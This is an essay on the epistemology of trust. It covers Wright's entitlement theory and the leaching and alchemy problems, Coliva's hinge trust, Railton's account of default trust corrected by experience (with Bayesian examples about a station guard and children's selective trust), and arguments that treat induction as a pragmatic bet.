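Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, point out that the problem also depends on what risk is. On one account, which Pritchard has defended, a risk is small if the world would have to be very different for the bad outcome to occur. If there is a material world, a world without one would be about as different as possible, so accepting that there is one carries almost no risk. On another account, a risk is small if the bad outcome would be abnormal and would call for special explanation.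 They argue that neither account supports leaching. The result for the first account is less reassuring than it sounds, because it assumes that there is a material world.

If risk means probability, the problem is more serious. The timetable can't exist unless a material world does, so the timetable's existence can't be more probable than the material world's. Moretti (2021), in *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, uses a probabilistic version of leaching to argue that entitlements to cornerstones sometimes can't secure evidence-based justification for ordinary beliefs. An entitlement must at least make it reasonable to be *highly* confident of the cornerstone. Wright's two conditions don't mention degrees of confidence. He does say that trust must exclude doubt, because people couldn't form ordinary beliefs otherwise, but a skeptic will say that perhaps people shouldn't form those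 beliefs.

### Alchemy

Davies raised the opposite worry, that trust might turn into evidence too easily, and called this "alchemy." If seeing a hand gives a person evidence that there is a hand, and evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever the claim entails, then she gets evidence for a material world by looking at her hand, though she began by trusting that there was one. Roxanne got "evidence" that her gauge was accurate in much the same way.

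Wright (2012), in *Warrant transmission and entitlement*, separates two principles that philosophers used to conflate. Closure says that if a person has a warrant for the premises of an obviously valid argument, there is also a warrant for its conclusion. Transmission is the stronger principle that she can *acquire* her warrant for the conclusion from the argument. Fred Dretske's zebra example shows the difference. A zoo visitor sees what look like zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules disguised to look exactly like zebras. The visitor may have good reason to rule out disguised mules, because zoos seldom go to such trouble, but she doesn't get that reason from the animals' appearance, since disguised mules would look the same.

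In 2004 Wright used such cases to block both leaching and alchemy. He held that closure is true of warrant in general, which includes entitlements, but not of evidence. The woman has evidence of the timetable and a warrant for the material world, but the second warrant is only an entitlement. Aidan McGlynn replied with an argument, based on one by John Hawthorne, that makes this position hard to maintain. Let H be "here is a hand" and M "there is a material world":

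1. Evidence for H is evidence for "H or M", because an "or" statement is true if either part of it is.
2. Since H entails M, "H or M" is true in exactly the same circumstances as M.
3. So evidence for H is evidence for M.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that evidence for a claim also supports the weaker claim that it or something else is true, or that evidence for one claim supports another that is obviously equivalent to it. In his later paper Wright denied neither and accepted a limited form of alchemy. He now says that looking at a hand provides evidence of a material world but doesn't make a material world any more credible. Suppose a person's confidence is 0.5 that there is a hand (H) and 0.95 that there is a material world (M) before she looks. Seeing the hand can raise her confidence in H, though never above 0.95. Her confidence in M doesn't change, and neither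 does her confidence in "H or M", which is equivalent to M. White's Bayesian objection to dogmatism set the same kind of limit.

Wright compares the person looking at her hand with a logician who has proved a theorem and then hears from a less able colleague that he has proved it too. The logician has more evidence than before but no reason to be more confident. However, the colleague's word adds nothing because the logician's own proof was already much better evidence, whereas the person looking at her hand had no evidence for M at all. It is odd that her first piece of evidence should make no difference. But whether or not we call it evidence, Wright is right that looking can't raise her confidence in M above the 0.95 she began with on trust alone, if she needed that much to take her experience at face value.

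Wright thinks that leaching doesn't return once he accepts closure for evidence, because the cornerstones now have some evidence in their favor. He concedes that the authority of this evidence still depends on prior trust. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* argues that he and his critics were wrong to think that leaching depends on closure. If so, Wright could not have prevented leaching by either accepting or rejecting closure.

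### Coliva's hinge trust

Wright treats trust as an attitude to propositions that needs a warrant. Coliva thinks trust comes earlier, as a stance of openness and unquestioning reliance that she calls hinge trust. Its objects can be propositions, but also people, eyesight, memory, textbooks or a climber's rope. An infant who can't yet weigh reasons already has this stance toward her parents and surroundings. In Wittgenstein's words, "The child learns by believing the adult." Through this trust she acquires a language, ways of finding things out and the hinges that go with them, and only then can she ask whether the people who taught her were reliable.

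Coliva concludes that philosophers should stop defining trust as reliance plus something else, such as goodwill or a readiness to feel betrayed. She describes asking her daughter to put on water for pasta and coming home to find that she hasn't. Coliva trusted her to do it, but it would be strange to feel betrayed over a ten-minute delay, so trust need not lead to resentment. The example doesn't completely refute Baier or Hawley, since a daughter, unlike a rope, can have goodwill and commitments. But Coliva's broader use of "trust" suits sight and memory, and makes it less awkward to say that people trust their own eyes.

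Coliva is further from Wright on what warrants trust. He thinks that trust involves risk and that an entitlement is needed to make the risk rational. She replies that hinge trust needs no rational support because it involves no risk, only dependence. This is hard to accept as it stands, because she also says that trust opens people to the possibility of being let down, which most people would call a risk. Her claim is more plausible for *de jure* hinges. If rational inquiry consists partly in taking for granted that there are physical objects, nobody can ask within rational inquiry whether doing so is a gamble. But then her answer depends on the constitutive account of hinges, and trust itself adds little.

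Wright and Coliva also disagree about whether small children trust their senses. Wright allows that a small child can learn by looking without placing any trust in her eyes, since she may have no concept of eyesight as a faculty. He thinks people begin to place this trust when they reflect on their claims to knowledge. Coliva thinks infants trust from the start. The disagreement is partly verbal, because trust for Wright is a way of accepting propositions, and for Coliva it need not be. In practice they give similar advice, which is to rely on our faculties without prior evidence and to stop if we get good reason to.

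Coliva is more specific about good reasons for distrust. If someone's sight fails in the dark, or their memory fails after a concussion, they have no reason to distrust these faculties in general, but they do if the failures continue in good light and good health. Trust is the default, but a parent may reasonably start out neutral about a new babysitter and check references, because so much is at stake. Coliva says people are gullible when they culpably ignore signs that someone or something is untrustworthy, and a default of trust doesn't require them to ignore such signs.

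This is hard to reconcile with her remark that people discount or explain away apparent evidence against hinges. Someone who buys two apples and three pears and finds four pieces of fruit in the bag assumes that one fell out rather than giving up "2 + 3 = 5". That is reasonable, but a person could protect almost any belief this way. If everyone had explained away the evidence against an earth-centered universe, the hinge Galileo challenged would still be in place.

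### Rival hinges

Wittgenstein imagines a king brought up to believe that the world began with him, and asks whether Moore could *prove* to him that the earth is older. Wittgenstein thinks Moore might convert the king, but only by bringing him to see the world differently. Elsewhere he describes people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He asks whether, in calling them wrong, we are only using our own practice to attack theirs, and writes that "at the end of reasons comes *persuasion*."

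Such passages suggest epistemic relativism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* describes this as the view that at least some claims about knowledge are only relatively true. On a version that fits the king's case, his belief is justified relative to his own hinges and unjustified relative to Moore's, and nothing further settles who is right. A talk at the University of Oslo (2023) defended a hinge epistemology that embraces relativism about hinges, but most other hinge epistemologists want to avoid it.

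The king is easier to criticize than Wittgenstein allows. He trusts his eyes and memory, believes his old nurse when she describes his infancy, and infers from fresh tracks that a deer passed in the night. Yet he refuses to infer from an oak's two hundred rings that it is older than he is, or to believe the nurse when she describes his grandfather. He can say that the world began when he did, with the rings and the nurse's memories already in place. No observation could refute this, because it predicts just what an old earth predicts. But his younger brother could likewise say that the world began at his own birth. The king would reject that because he remembers earlier days, and the nurse can reject the king's view for the same reason. The king accepts memory as evidence against his brother's view but not against his own, and only the disputed belief could justify the difference. Moore can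 point this out in terms the king already accepts, which gives the king a reason to change his mind even if it doesn't persuade him.

Pritchard thinks disputes about hinges can generally be settled indirectly like this, by working on beliefs the two sides share. The king's case also fits Coliva's distinction, since his hinge is *de facto* and he shares our *de jure* ones. People who consult an oracle also share many *de jure* hinges. They use their eyes to find the oracle and their memory to recall what it told them, so they can keep a record of its predictions, as the owner of a crystal ball could.

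Yudkowsky's imaginary beings are harder to persuade. They expect whatever has happened often to stop happening, so they reject a hinge that Coliva might count as *de jure*, and repeated failure makes them expect success. She can say that they aren't rational, given what rationality consists of, but they can say the same about us. Piedrahita, in *Can Hinge Epistemology Close the Door on Epistemic Relativism?* (2021), argues that both Coliva's view and Pritchard's remain open to this sort of standoff. Piedrahita proposes instead that people hold hinges in a belief-like way and can rationally revise them. That would help where the two sides share enough common ground to guide revision, but it is hard to see how it could help with beings who draw the opposite lesson from everything that happens.

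### Telling a hinge from a prejudice

Relativism would matter less if real hinges were easy to recognize. Suppose a clerk has always taken it for granted that people from the next valley are liars. This belief guides what he asks and whom he believes, and when one of them turns out to be honest, he assumes she wants something. If a hinge were just whatever a person acts on without doubt, or is certain of regardless of reasons, the clerk's prejudice would count as one.

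Wright's second condition excludes it. The clerk can check what his neighbors tell him by going to look, and he already trusts his eyes more than his opinion of the valley. Coliva can criticize him too, because she holds that distrust is rational only after serious or repeated breaches of trust, and the neighbors have committed none. Both criticisms are good, but they will persuade the clerk only if his prejudice doesn't distort what he sees, as Jill's fear distorted how Jack's face looked to her; if it does, his trust in his own judgment is blinding.

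Other cases pass Wright's tests when they shouldn't. He himself asks what would prevent an entitlement to "wood spirits, ectoplasm, gods". Villagers might believe they have a special sense for spirits that nobody can see or hear. Nothing they observe conflicts with the beliefs they form through this sense, and they can check it only by using it again. They seem to meet both conditions. Wright's reply to a similar case is that people may be entitled to trust a faculty without being entitled to any particular theory of what it detects. The villagers could then trust their sense without being entitled to believe in spirits, but they would struggle to see why the same reasoning doesn't also rule out an entitlement to believe in matter. In 2014 Wright called the task of separating entitlements from prejudices perhaps the greatest challenge his theory still faced.

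One might require that a presupposition be indispensable. The villagers could give up the spirits and still find out about everything else, whereas without memory they could find out about almost nothing. But a strict version of this requirement would also exclude sight, since blind people inquire well without it. Sight differs in another way from the villagers' sense for spirits, because we would soon discover by touch if our eyes made random errors, while the villagers would notice nothing if their sense misled them every day of their lives.

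## Railton: trust that starts without evidence and stays open to correction

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, holds that people must begin by trusting their senses, memory and reasoning without evidence, and that this trust later allows them to notice when one of these fails. He bases this view on the fact that people who trust their eyes often discover that they saw wrongly.

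### Blind without being blinding

Railton wrote in a 2004 chapter, *How to Engage Reason*, that "default trust, however 'blind', is not inherently blinding" (quoted in the 2009 blog post *Skepticism, Rationality and Default Trust*). The trust is blind because nobody has a reason for it beforehand, but people can still learn from relying on it, and Railton's example is the regress of reasons itself. Suppose a man hopes to have a reason for everything he believes, and a skeptic uses Agrippa's trilemma to show him that this is impossible. To follow the skeptic, the man has to trust his understanding of English, his memory of the premises and his sense of what follows from them. He has no argument for any of these, yet by relying on them he learns the unwelcome fact that he cannot have a reason for everything he believes.

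The example shows only that default trust can leave a person open to bad news, and Railton's use of the word "inherently" commits him to no more than that.

Railton also uses the example against the skeptic. Hume had noticed that skeptics are strangely unskeptical about arguments and their own powers of thought. Railton adds that they trust their command of language. Without that confidence, a skeptic could not set out to give a recipe or an argument for skepticism. A reader of the blog post objected that people may assume that their faculties work in order to show that they don't. That objection is fair if Railton meant to prove the skeptic's conclusion false. But he also makes a more modest point, that people argue on purpose and rely on memory and language while they do it, whatever they conclude.

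### Projecting the past and waiting for the result

Railton's explanation of how blind trust can lead to discoveries comes from Hume. *Moral Learning* describes a gap Hume saw between what the senses supply and what people believe. A person sees particular things for a short time but forms general beliefs about other times and places. Earlier philosophers had tried to fill the gap with innate ideas. Railton answers that an innate idea can be false, and that even a correct innate rule still has to be applied to particular cases. If a person needed another rule to apply it, she would face a regress like the one in Carroll's dialogue.

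On Railton's reading, Hume thought that people extend the patterns they have met to new cases without first inferring that they are justified in doing so. This gives them expectations that later events can disappoint, even if it looks reckless. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume imagines someone who has found that nineteen ships in twenty return to port. When he watches twenty ships leave, he pictures nineteen coming home and one sinking. Experience, in Hume's phrase, "broke into pieces" his simple expectation that ships come back, in proportion to the past returns and losses. Railton therefore thinks that Hume was skeptical about what pure reason can achieve, but not about whether belief can put people in touch with the world.

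Railton's definition of belief has the same parts. In a 2017 chapter, quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 52* (2018), he says that to believe something is to trust, to some degree, a representation of how things are. This trust produces an expectation that things will be that way, and it tends to grow when later experience meets the expectation and shrink when experience violates it. The PhilPeople abstract of his paper *Reliance, Trust, and Belief* (2014) similarly lists, among the obvious features of belief, that its strength varies spontaneously with experience. If Railton is right, a state that no experience could weaken would not be a belief. Pritchard could agree, since he denies that hinges are beliefs of the kind that respond to reasons.

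Rats go through the same steps without any reasoning about reliability. Railton describes experiments on rats that had explored a maze in which a food tray opened with a click:

1. Trust: the rat relies on a map of the maze that it has built up in its brain.
2. Expectation: as it nears a junction, activity in the map runs ahead along the possible paths.
3. Action: it takes one of them.
4. Discrepancy: it doesn't hear the click.
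5. Revision: activity in the map can then spread down the other arm of the maze, and the rat turns around.

The rat found the mistake by relying on its map to expect a click and on its hearing to notice that none came, without ever assessing whether the map was reliable.

Railton counts this kind of responsiveness as part of rationality. The University of Oxford's *(1/6) 2018 John Locke Lectures* (2018) summarizes a lecture series in which he distinguishes rationality in the narrow sense, which is proper reasoning, from a broader capacity to respond well to reasons in perceiving, believing, wanting and acting. Reasoning depends on this broader capacity, since otherwise it would run into a regress like Carroll's. So when someone asks what reason the woman at the station has for trusting her eyes, Railton would ask instead whether her trust responds to the reasons she encounters, though a skeptic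 may feel that this doesn't answer the original question.

Change in response to experience isn't always correction. *On Desire 2018. Part 52* makes this point about desires, noting that a person's weight also changes when she eats a lot of chocolate cake. Railton has a good answer for belief, because a belief comes with an expectation that experience can meet or violate. The example is still a useful warning about trust, which can rise or fall with a person's mood while the trusted source stays equally reliable.

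### Why a learner can't start without expectations

In *Rational Desire and Rationality in Desire*, which *Skepticism, Rationality and Default Trust* also quotes, Railton argues against starting with no expectations and letting experience decide. He uses a result by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose a train is either punctual or late each day, and a newcomer to the town considers every possible history equally likely. For eleven days there are 2^11, or 2,048, possible histories. After ten punctual days only two are left, one in which the train is punctual on the eleventh day and one in which it is late. These two are still equally likely, so the newcomer gives the train a probability of 1/2 of being punctual, as he would even after a thousand punctual days.

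His sister tries to be neutral in another way. She assumes that the train has some fixed long-run rate of punctuality and considers every rate equally likely. After s punctual days and f late ones, her probability that the next train will be punctual is:

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

After ten punctual days, the sister's probability that the next train will be on time is 11/12, or about 0.92, while her brother's is still 1/2. Both gave the first train a probability of 1/2, and both can claim to have been fair. But the brother was certain that punctuality is like the toss of a fair coin, and a run of heads doesn't make a coin known to be fair any more likely to land heads next time. His apparent neutrality was an opinion that no experience could change, so it prevents him from learning as much as any trust could.

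Carnap's result shows that a learner needs *some* expectation that connects the past with the future, but not that the sister has the right one. Yudkowsky's imaginary beings also have such an expectation, but it runs backward, so every new observation makes them more wrong. The blog post's author concedes something similar in a discussion below the post. A man who believed that he was a brain in a vat could repeat the post's whole case against skepticism without justifying his belief at all.

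### How many failures it takes

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent how firmly someone trusts a source. It has two parameters, a and b, which work like counts of past successes and failures, even if the person hasn't observed any. Her expectation that the source will be right next time is a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. The sister's neutral starting point is Beta(1, 1).

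Suppose that three visitors ask a station guard which platform they need. None of them has any evidence about him. Over the next ten questions he is right twice and wrong eight times, and if he goes on like this, their trust develops as follows:

| Starting trust | Before | After ten answers | Answers until trust falls to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Beta(800, 200) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1,000 |
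| Certainty that he is always right | 1 | 1 | It never falls |

The visitor with Beta(8, 2) ends at 10/20, or 50%, and the visitor with Beta(800, 200) ends at 802/1,010, or about 79%. They began with the same confidence and would have walked to the same platform on the first day. Both can be criticized equally for lacking evidence, but the second needs a hundred times as many answers to change her mind. The visitor who is certain has ruled out that the guard could be wrong, so when he sends her to an empty platform, she has to conclude that she misheard him or that the train left early.

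A person can take evidence into account and still change her trust very little. A commuter who has heard the guard give a thousand answers, eight hundred of them correct, might also have a trust of about Beta(800, 200), and ten more answers should barely change it. The visitor has the same numbers but hasn't heard the thousand answers. Even the commuter may learn too slowly if a new guard has taken over. If she gives the old record a hundredth of its former weight, she is back at Beta(8, 2) and will soon learn how reliable the new guard is. Railton cites research on people who adjust how fast they learn according to how much the outcomes vary.

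Starting with trust also has an advantage over starting with distrust, because relying on people produces evidence about them. Railton notes that infants learn about adults from the consequences of relying on them. Suppose a visitor follows the guard's directions only if she thinks he is more likely to be right than wrong. If she starts by giving him a 0.8 chance of being right and he is usually wrong, missing a few trains will correct her. If she starts at 0.3 and he is nearly always right, she will never follow his directions and may never discover her mistake. The clerk who thinks that everyone from the next valley lies has the same problem. The visitor could still correct her distrust by listening to the guard's directions without following them, then checking whether they were right. Trusting first is a good way to learn only when mistakes do little harm, which is why Coliva's parent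 checks a babysitter's references.

### Noticing a failure takes a second source

The visitors know that the guard was wrong because they saw an empty platform. Somebody who counts a failure always relies on another source to recognize it. Suppose that a person has 0.80 trust in one source and consults another about the same yes-or-no question. The sources make their errors independently, and they disagree. If t is her trust in the other source, the probability that her original source was right is:

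0.8(1 − t) / [0.8(1 − t) + 0.2t]

| Trust in the other source | Probability that the original source was right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

Suppose a person checks one source against another and they disagree. If she trusts the second source no more than a coin toss, she learns nothing from the disagreement. If she trusts both equally, she learns that one of them is wrong but not which. The more she trusts the second source, the more she can learn about the first when they disagree. So if she tried to be careful by withdrawing her trust from everything at once, she would never catch an error.

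Using one source twice doesn't avoid this. When Roxanne reads her gauge twice in a parked car, she can notice a mismatch only if she remembers the first reading. Railton's mechanism also can't expose a lifelong deception that affects every source alike.

Children sometimes use what other people tell them to correct their own perceptions. Railton reports that children aged three to six who better understand the difference between appearance and reality are more willing to give some credence to a person who contradicts what they think they saw. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he hopes that artificial intelligence could likewise help correct people's ethical views, since it wouldn't share all of their starting assumptions. He adds that people will have to give such systems some autonomy and trust.

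### How children revise their trust in adults

Railton thinks children start with some default trust in adults and in their own senses. In the first three years, they tend to need more evidence to credit an adult with a bad trait than with a good one. But they keep track of how adults behave, including toward other people. By 12 months, infants can reliably tell an adult who is unable to do something from one who is unwilling. By 16 months, they pay extra attention to wrong names for objects and to the people who use them. Between three and four, children use what they have seen of an adult's accuracy, honesty and good will to decide whether to believe that adult about a new word, a hidden object or an unfamiliar food.

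In the usual experiment on new words, a child watches two adults name familiar things. One names them correctly, while the other calls a ball a shoe. The adults then give different names to something the child has never seen, and the experimenter notes which name she adopts. To choose well, she has to remember which adult was wrong, and she can recognize the mistake only because she trusts her memory of what a ball is called.

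These studies don't all support Railton equally. An infant who stares at a person who has misnamed a ball has noticed a discrepancy, but she may be amused or puzzled and trust the person as much as before. The choices of older children are better evidence that trust gets revised. As children get older, they become more willing to rely on a stranger who has been reliable than on a familiar caregiver who has been less reliable. This may be the best evidence, because a caregiver presumably starts with far more trust. Railton also describes how children of three or four respond to a substitute teacher. They raise their hands before speaking if she tells them to, but if she tells them to jab the next child with a pencil instead, they refuse and explain that it would hurt. Most of this research, however, is about trust in adults, whom a child can check against what she sees, and it provides much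 less evidence about how children come to correct their own perception.

A child who tracks both what an adult knows and what he intends can learn faster than someone who keeps a single score. Suppose that there is a sweet in one of two boxes, and an adult tells a girl which one. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he knows where it is and wants to help, a 15 percent chance that he is guessing, and a 5 percent chance that he knows and wants to mislead her. If he keeps sending her to the wrong box, her view of him changes as follows:

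| Wrong answers | Knows and helps | Guesses | Knows and misleads | Chance that his next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

After three wrong answers, she should open the box he *doesn't* point to. If she had kept just one score that started at the same level, say Beta(7, 1), she would still expect him to be right 64 percent of the time. A person can therefore start with a lot of trust and lose it quickly, if she has some idea of how a source might go wrong. This girl loses trust too quickly in one respect. She assumes that a helpful adult who knows the answer never makes a slip, so a single slip would convince her for good that he was unhelpful or didn't know the answer.

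### Trusting without asking

The philosopher Edward Hinchman thinks that trusting someone involves staying open to correction, even though it also usually involves not checking up on him, and the two may seem hard to combine. On his view, a woman can trust a man without having judged him worthy of trust, and without enough evidence to do so. But she must be disposed to withhold her trust if she meets good evidence that he is unworthy. This disposition distinguishes trust from a leap of faith. Hinchman applies the same account to a person's trust in her own earlier self, as when she acts on yesterday's decision without reconsidering her reasons, so it extends naturally to memory.

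C. Thi Nguyen gives a contrary account, on which trust is an unquestioning attitude. To trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. People can trust ropes and floors in this way, as well as friends. The attitude is useful because nobody could climb a cliff while reconsidering every piece of equipment. But on this account, all trust makes people at least slightly slower to consider evidence against what they trust.

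Railton's mechanism suggests how Hinchman and Nguyen could both be partly right. The rat in the maze didn't question its map, yet it responded as soon as the click failed to come. A climber who never thinks about her rope will still look up at once if she feels it slip. She tracks the rope through her expectations while her mind is on the next hold, and when one is violated, she asks whether the rope is secure, a question she had set aside.

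This won't help if the fault grows slowly. A man whose hearing fades over ten years hears about as well each day as he did the day before. His expectations fall along with his hearing, so nothing surprises him, and he may decide that people have started to mumble. He would accept the result of a hearing test, but he sees no reason to ask for one. The woman at the station did better when she had her eyes tested although nothing seemed wrong. Occasional deliberate checks can find errors that a person would never notice by waiting for a surprise.

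### Moral intuitions and missing feedback

Railton extends his account to moral intuitions, which are immediate judgments that something is right or wrong. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, points to growing evidence that the affective system, which produces emotions such as fear and trust, learns flexibly and keeps updating its evaluations. Some psychologists, by contrast, regard moral intuitions as automatic, push-button reactions. If experience has trained these intuitions, though, they may deserve some of the trust that people give to a practised eye.

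Railton's main example is the trolley problem. Many people would switch a runaway trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five, but they wouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, even though the death toll would be the same. Railton polled his students on such cases for years and found their answers surprisingly consistent. He thinks they were imagining what sort of person would push the man, and whether they would want to live with such a person. When they approved of a violent act, such as defense against a terrorist attack, they said they would trust the person more for doing it. Psychologists have also found that people who say they would push tend to be more antisocial and less troubled by harm.

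So the students may have learned something true about people who push. But it doesn't follow that pushing is wrong, because a callous person can sometimes do the right thing.

The psychologist Joshua Greene agrees with Railton that it is important to understand how moral intuition works, but he is less optimistic about relying on it. Greene thinks moral philosophy should mainly try to solve moral problems, which arise when people disagree with one another or are torn themselves. He expects intuitions to fail often in such cases, even if they come from sophisticated learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes the related argument that philosophers shouldn't rely on moral intuitions in arguments without giving reasons to trust them, even if the intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning.

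These criticisms are persuasive because even an excellent learner needs feedback. The rat finds out at once that no tray has opened, but a person who judges wrongly about the footbridge gets no comparable feedback. Railton himself relies heavily on feedback when he defends ordinary thinking against psychologists who have found it full of bias. He points out that they mostly asked for explicit answers to word problems, and that some of the errors don't persist when people can learn from experience during the task. By the same reasoning, intuitions about rare or imaginary cases should be among the least trustworthy.

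Demanding reasons is also easier to justify when a philosopher appeals to an intuition than when an infant trusts her eyes, because only the philosopher is trying to convince someone who may not share the intuition. The critics have therefore shown that default trust shouldn't last forever in every area, but not that infants shouldn't start with it.

Biased feedback can be worse than none. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton recalls that when he was growing up, a person lost his social standing if others discovered that he was gay, and people believed all sorts of things about what gay people were like. In the 1990s many gay people came out, and others learned that they already had gay friends and colleagues whom they admired. Railton says that heterosexual people had been working from a bad set of data. Some of them may have been willing to revise their opinions, but those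 opinions made it dangerous for gay people to be open, and so helped hide the evidence that the opinions were wrong.

People can also misread the evidence they get. Suppose a man's hunches about who is honest are right only half the time, but he explains away three out of every four failures and so counts 87.5 percent of his hunches as successes. If his initial trust in them was Beta(8, 2), then after a thousand hunches it will be 883/1,010, or about 0.87. Starting with the neutral Beta(1, 1) would hardly have helped, since 876/1,002 is also about 0.87. He adjusts his trust after every hunch and may sincerely consider himself open-minded, but his trust is blind because he counts most of his failures as successes.

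### Assumptions that nobody can prove

Railton doesn't claim to have proved that the senses or memory are reliable. He says in the interview that if somebody asked him to show that his supposed knowledge is real, he would have to admit that he can't, because any demonstration would presuppose some knowledge. He would point instead to the ways people criticize one another's evidence, and to the science and technology that these practices have made possible. This track record can't persuade anyone who doubts the sources it relies on, such as the senses and memory, and Railton accepts that people who start as skeptics will remain skeptics.

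Sextus objected that if one person may assume something without proof, his opponent may assume the opposite. Railton imagines an opponent who replaces the concept of knowledge with one called "shmowledge", and he grants that he couldn't prove her wrong. But he denies that all unproved assumptions are arbitrary. In his view, an assumption is "not arbitrary if you're willing to use it critically", that is, if you could find yourself in a situation where you would give it up. For example, a concept may turn out to be confused, or to fit only cases that nobody thought it covered.

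This usefully distinguishes trust from bare assumption. The visitor who began with Beta(8, 2) can describe the experiences that would make her stop trusting the guard, whereas the visitor who was certain of him can't. The villagers can't describe any experience that would make them stop trusting their sense for spirits, so their trust fails the test too.

Trust in memory as a whole may also fail the test. A woman can discover that she is bad at remembering names, or that she is wrong about the week before her concussion. But to discover that her memory *never* works, she would have to remember its failures. It is hard to see how she could reason her way to giving up memory altogether, although trust in memory is one of the things Railton thinks infants can't do without. He could reply that the test applies to particular uses of memory, each of which she can give up while relying on others.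 That is plausible, and it fits Neurath's picture of the sailors, but then the test doesn't protect her reliance on memory in general as it protects her trust in the guard.

At the end of the interview, Railton describes rationality as revising one's starting assumptions, or priors, in light of evidence and argument. He thinks people become more rational as they expose their priors to more varied and representative evidence. A skeptic will object that explaining how people correct their trust doesn't justify starting with it. Railton could partly answer by showing that the starting point often stops mattering. If one visitor begins with Beta(8, 2) and another with Beta(2, 8), their estimates of the guard's reliability start at 0.80 and 0.20. After he has given a thousand answers, seven hundred of them right, their initial opinions have almost no influence, and their estimates are 0.701 and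 0.695. But they come to agree only because they count the same answers as right, and they do that by looking to see which platform the train is on, so every one of the thousand observations depends on trust in their own eyes.

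## Whether trust without argument is rationally permissible

Default trust may be unreasonable at the start even if people can correct it later. Philosophers who defend such trust often make quite different claims about it.

### Four verdicts

Someone who defends the woman at the station for trusting her eyes might mean any of these:

- Her trust is unavoidable: she couldn't stop if she tried.
- It is excusable: nobody should blame her for it, even if it falls short of some standard.
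- It is permitted: it meets the standards for reasonable belief, although a person who withheld trust might meet them too.
- It is required: she would be unreasonable to withhold it.

A man with a high fever is certain that the wallpaper is crawling. He can't help believing this and nobody blames him, but his belief isn't reasonable if the aim is to believe what is true. So the fact that people can't help trusting their senses shows at most that their trust is excusable.

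Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, sets out how one might argue that we are permitted to use our own faculties because we can't help using them. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and a person can't form any beliefs without using her own faculties. So if she is to have beliefs, she has no duty to avoid using her faculties, and she is permitted to do whatever she has no duty to avoid. Fricker points out that this is a weak sense of "permitted", which gives the person's faculties no positive support. The feverish man also has permission in this sense. Fricker also denies that being unable to stop believing something is a reason to believe it.

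People can't avoid using their faculties in general, but they can often avoid a particular use. The woman can decide not to rely on her memory of a phone number, or not to believe her eyes at a magic show. So an excuse for trusting memory in general doesn't automatically cover her trust in her memory of the number.

### Betting on induction

Hans Reichenbach recommended induction as a good bet. He compared a person who reasons inductively to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a trail with his stick. The trail might lead over a precipice, but following it is his only chance of getting out.

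Wright explains the reasoning with a similar case. Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is a fruit he has never seen before. If the fruit is nourishing, he will survive only if he eats it. If it isn't, he will die whether or not he eats it. Eating is better in one case and no worse in the other, so he should eat, even though he has no evidence that the fruit is safe.

Reichenbach thought that induction has a similar advantage over other methods of prediction. Suppose an oracle's forecasts keep coming true. A person who reasons inductively will notice this and begin to rely on the oracle. So if any method works in the long run, induction will work too. The argument is clever because it doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. But a person who trusted a good oracle from the first day would do better for a while.

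Reichenbach's argument also doesn't determine which inductive rule to use. Suppose the 9:10 train has been punctual on all ten recorded days. One traveler uses the recorded rate, 100 percent, as her estimate of how often it will be punctual. Another adds a thousand imaginary late trains to the record, so his estimate is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If the train is always punctual, his estimate will eventually approach 100 percent too. Only the first traveler will get to the platform on time this week, but Reichenbach's argument supports both equally.

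Even where the bet is a good one, it seems to justify acting on induction without justifying belief. The blind man can follow the trail without believing that it leads anywhere. For this reason Wright at first set Reichenbach's approach aside. He later returned to it and made trust itself one of the options, which gives what he calls strategic entitlement:

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
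|---|---|---|
| Trust induction | Many true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |
| Don't trust it | Few true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |

Wright considers the objection that people can't choose what to trust. He replies that if trusting induction would be rational for someone who *could* choose whether to, it is also rational for people who trust it by nature or training.

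The bigger problem is in the right-hand column, where nature is haphazard. Trusting and not trusting come out equal there because Wright counts only true and useful beliefs. But a person who trusted induction in such a world would acquire many false beliefs, while a person who suspended judgment would acquire none. So unlike Crusoe, who has nothing to lose by eating the fruit, someone who wants to avoid error has something to lose by trusting.

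Suppose trust scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and suspending judgment scores 0. If p is the probability that trust is right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is above 0 only if p is above one half. If an error costs c instead of 1, trust is the better bet only if p is above c/(1 + c):

| Cost of being wrong | Trust beats suspending judgment if its chance of being right is |
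|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 |
| 1 | above 0.5 |
| 9 | above 0.9 |

Wright's table corresponds to the top row, where errors do no harm. In the other rows, the argument depends on an estimate of how likely induction is to succeed, which is what the skeptic disputes. Induction's past successes can't justify that estimate, because inferring it from them would itself be an induction.

A defender could reply that suspending judgment is harmful too, since a person who didn't expect bread to nourish them would starve. But the Pyrrhonists claimed to live by appearances without holding beliefs. If they could do that, the practical benefits of induction are a reason to act on it, not to trust it. Wright himself says an argument is needed to show that a person couldn't manage while treating the external world as merely a useful hypothesis.

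### The wrong kind of reason

Even if the bet were clearly a good one, it might still be the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because believers gain eternal bliss if God exists and lose nothing if he doesn't. A person who accepts this argument has a reason to *want* to believe in God, but she has learned nothing about whether God exists. Fricker holds that a reason to believe something must bear on whether it is true. Loyalty, politeness or convenience is at most a reason to try to acquire a belief.

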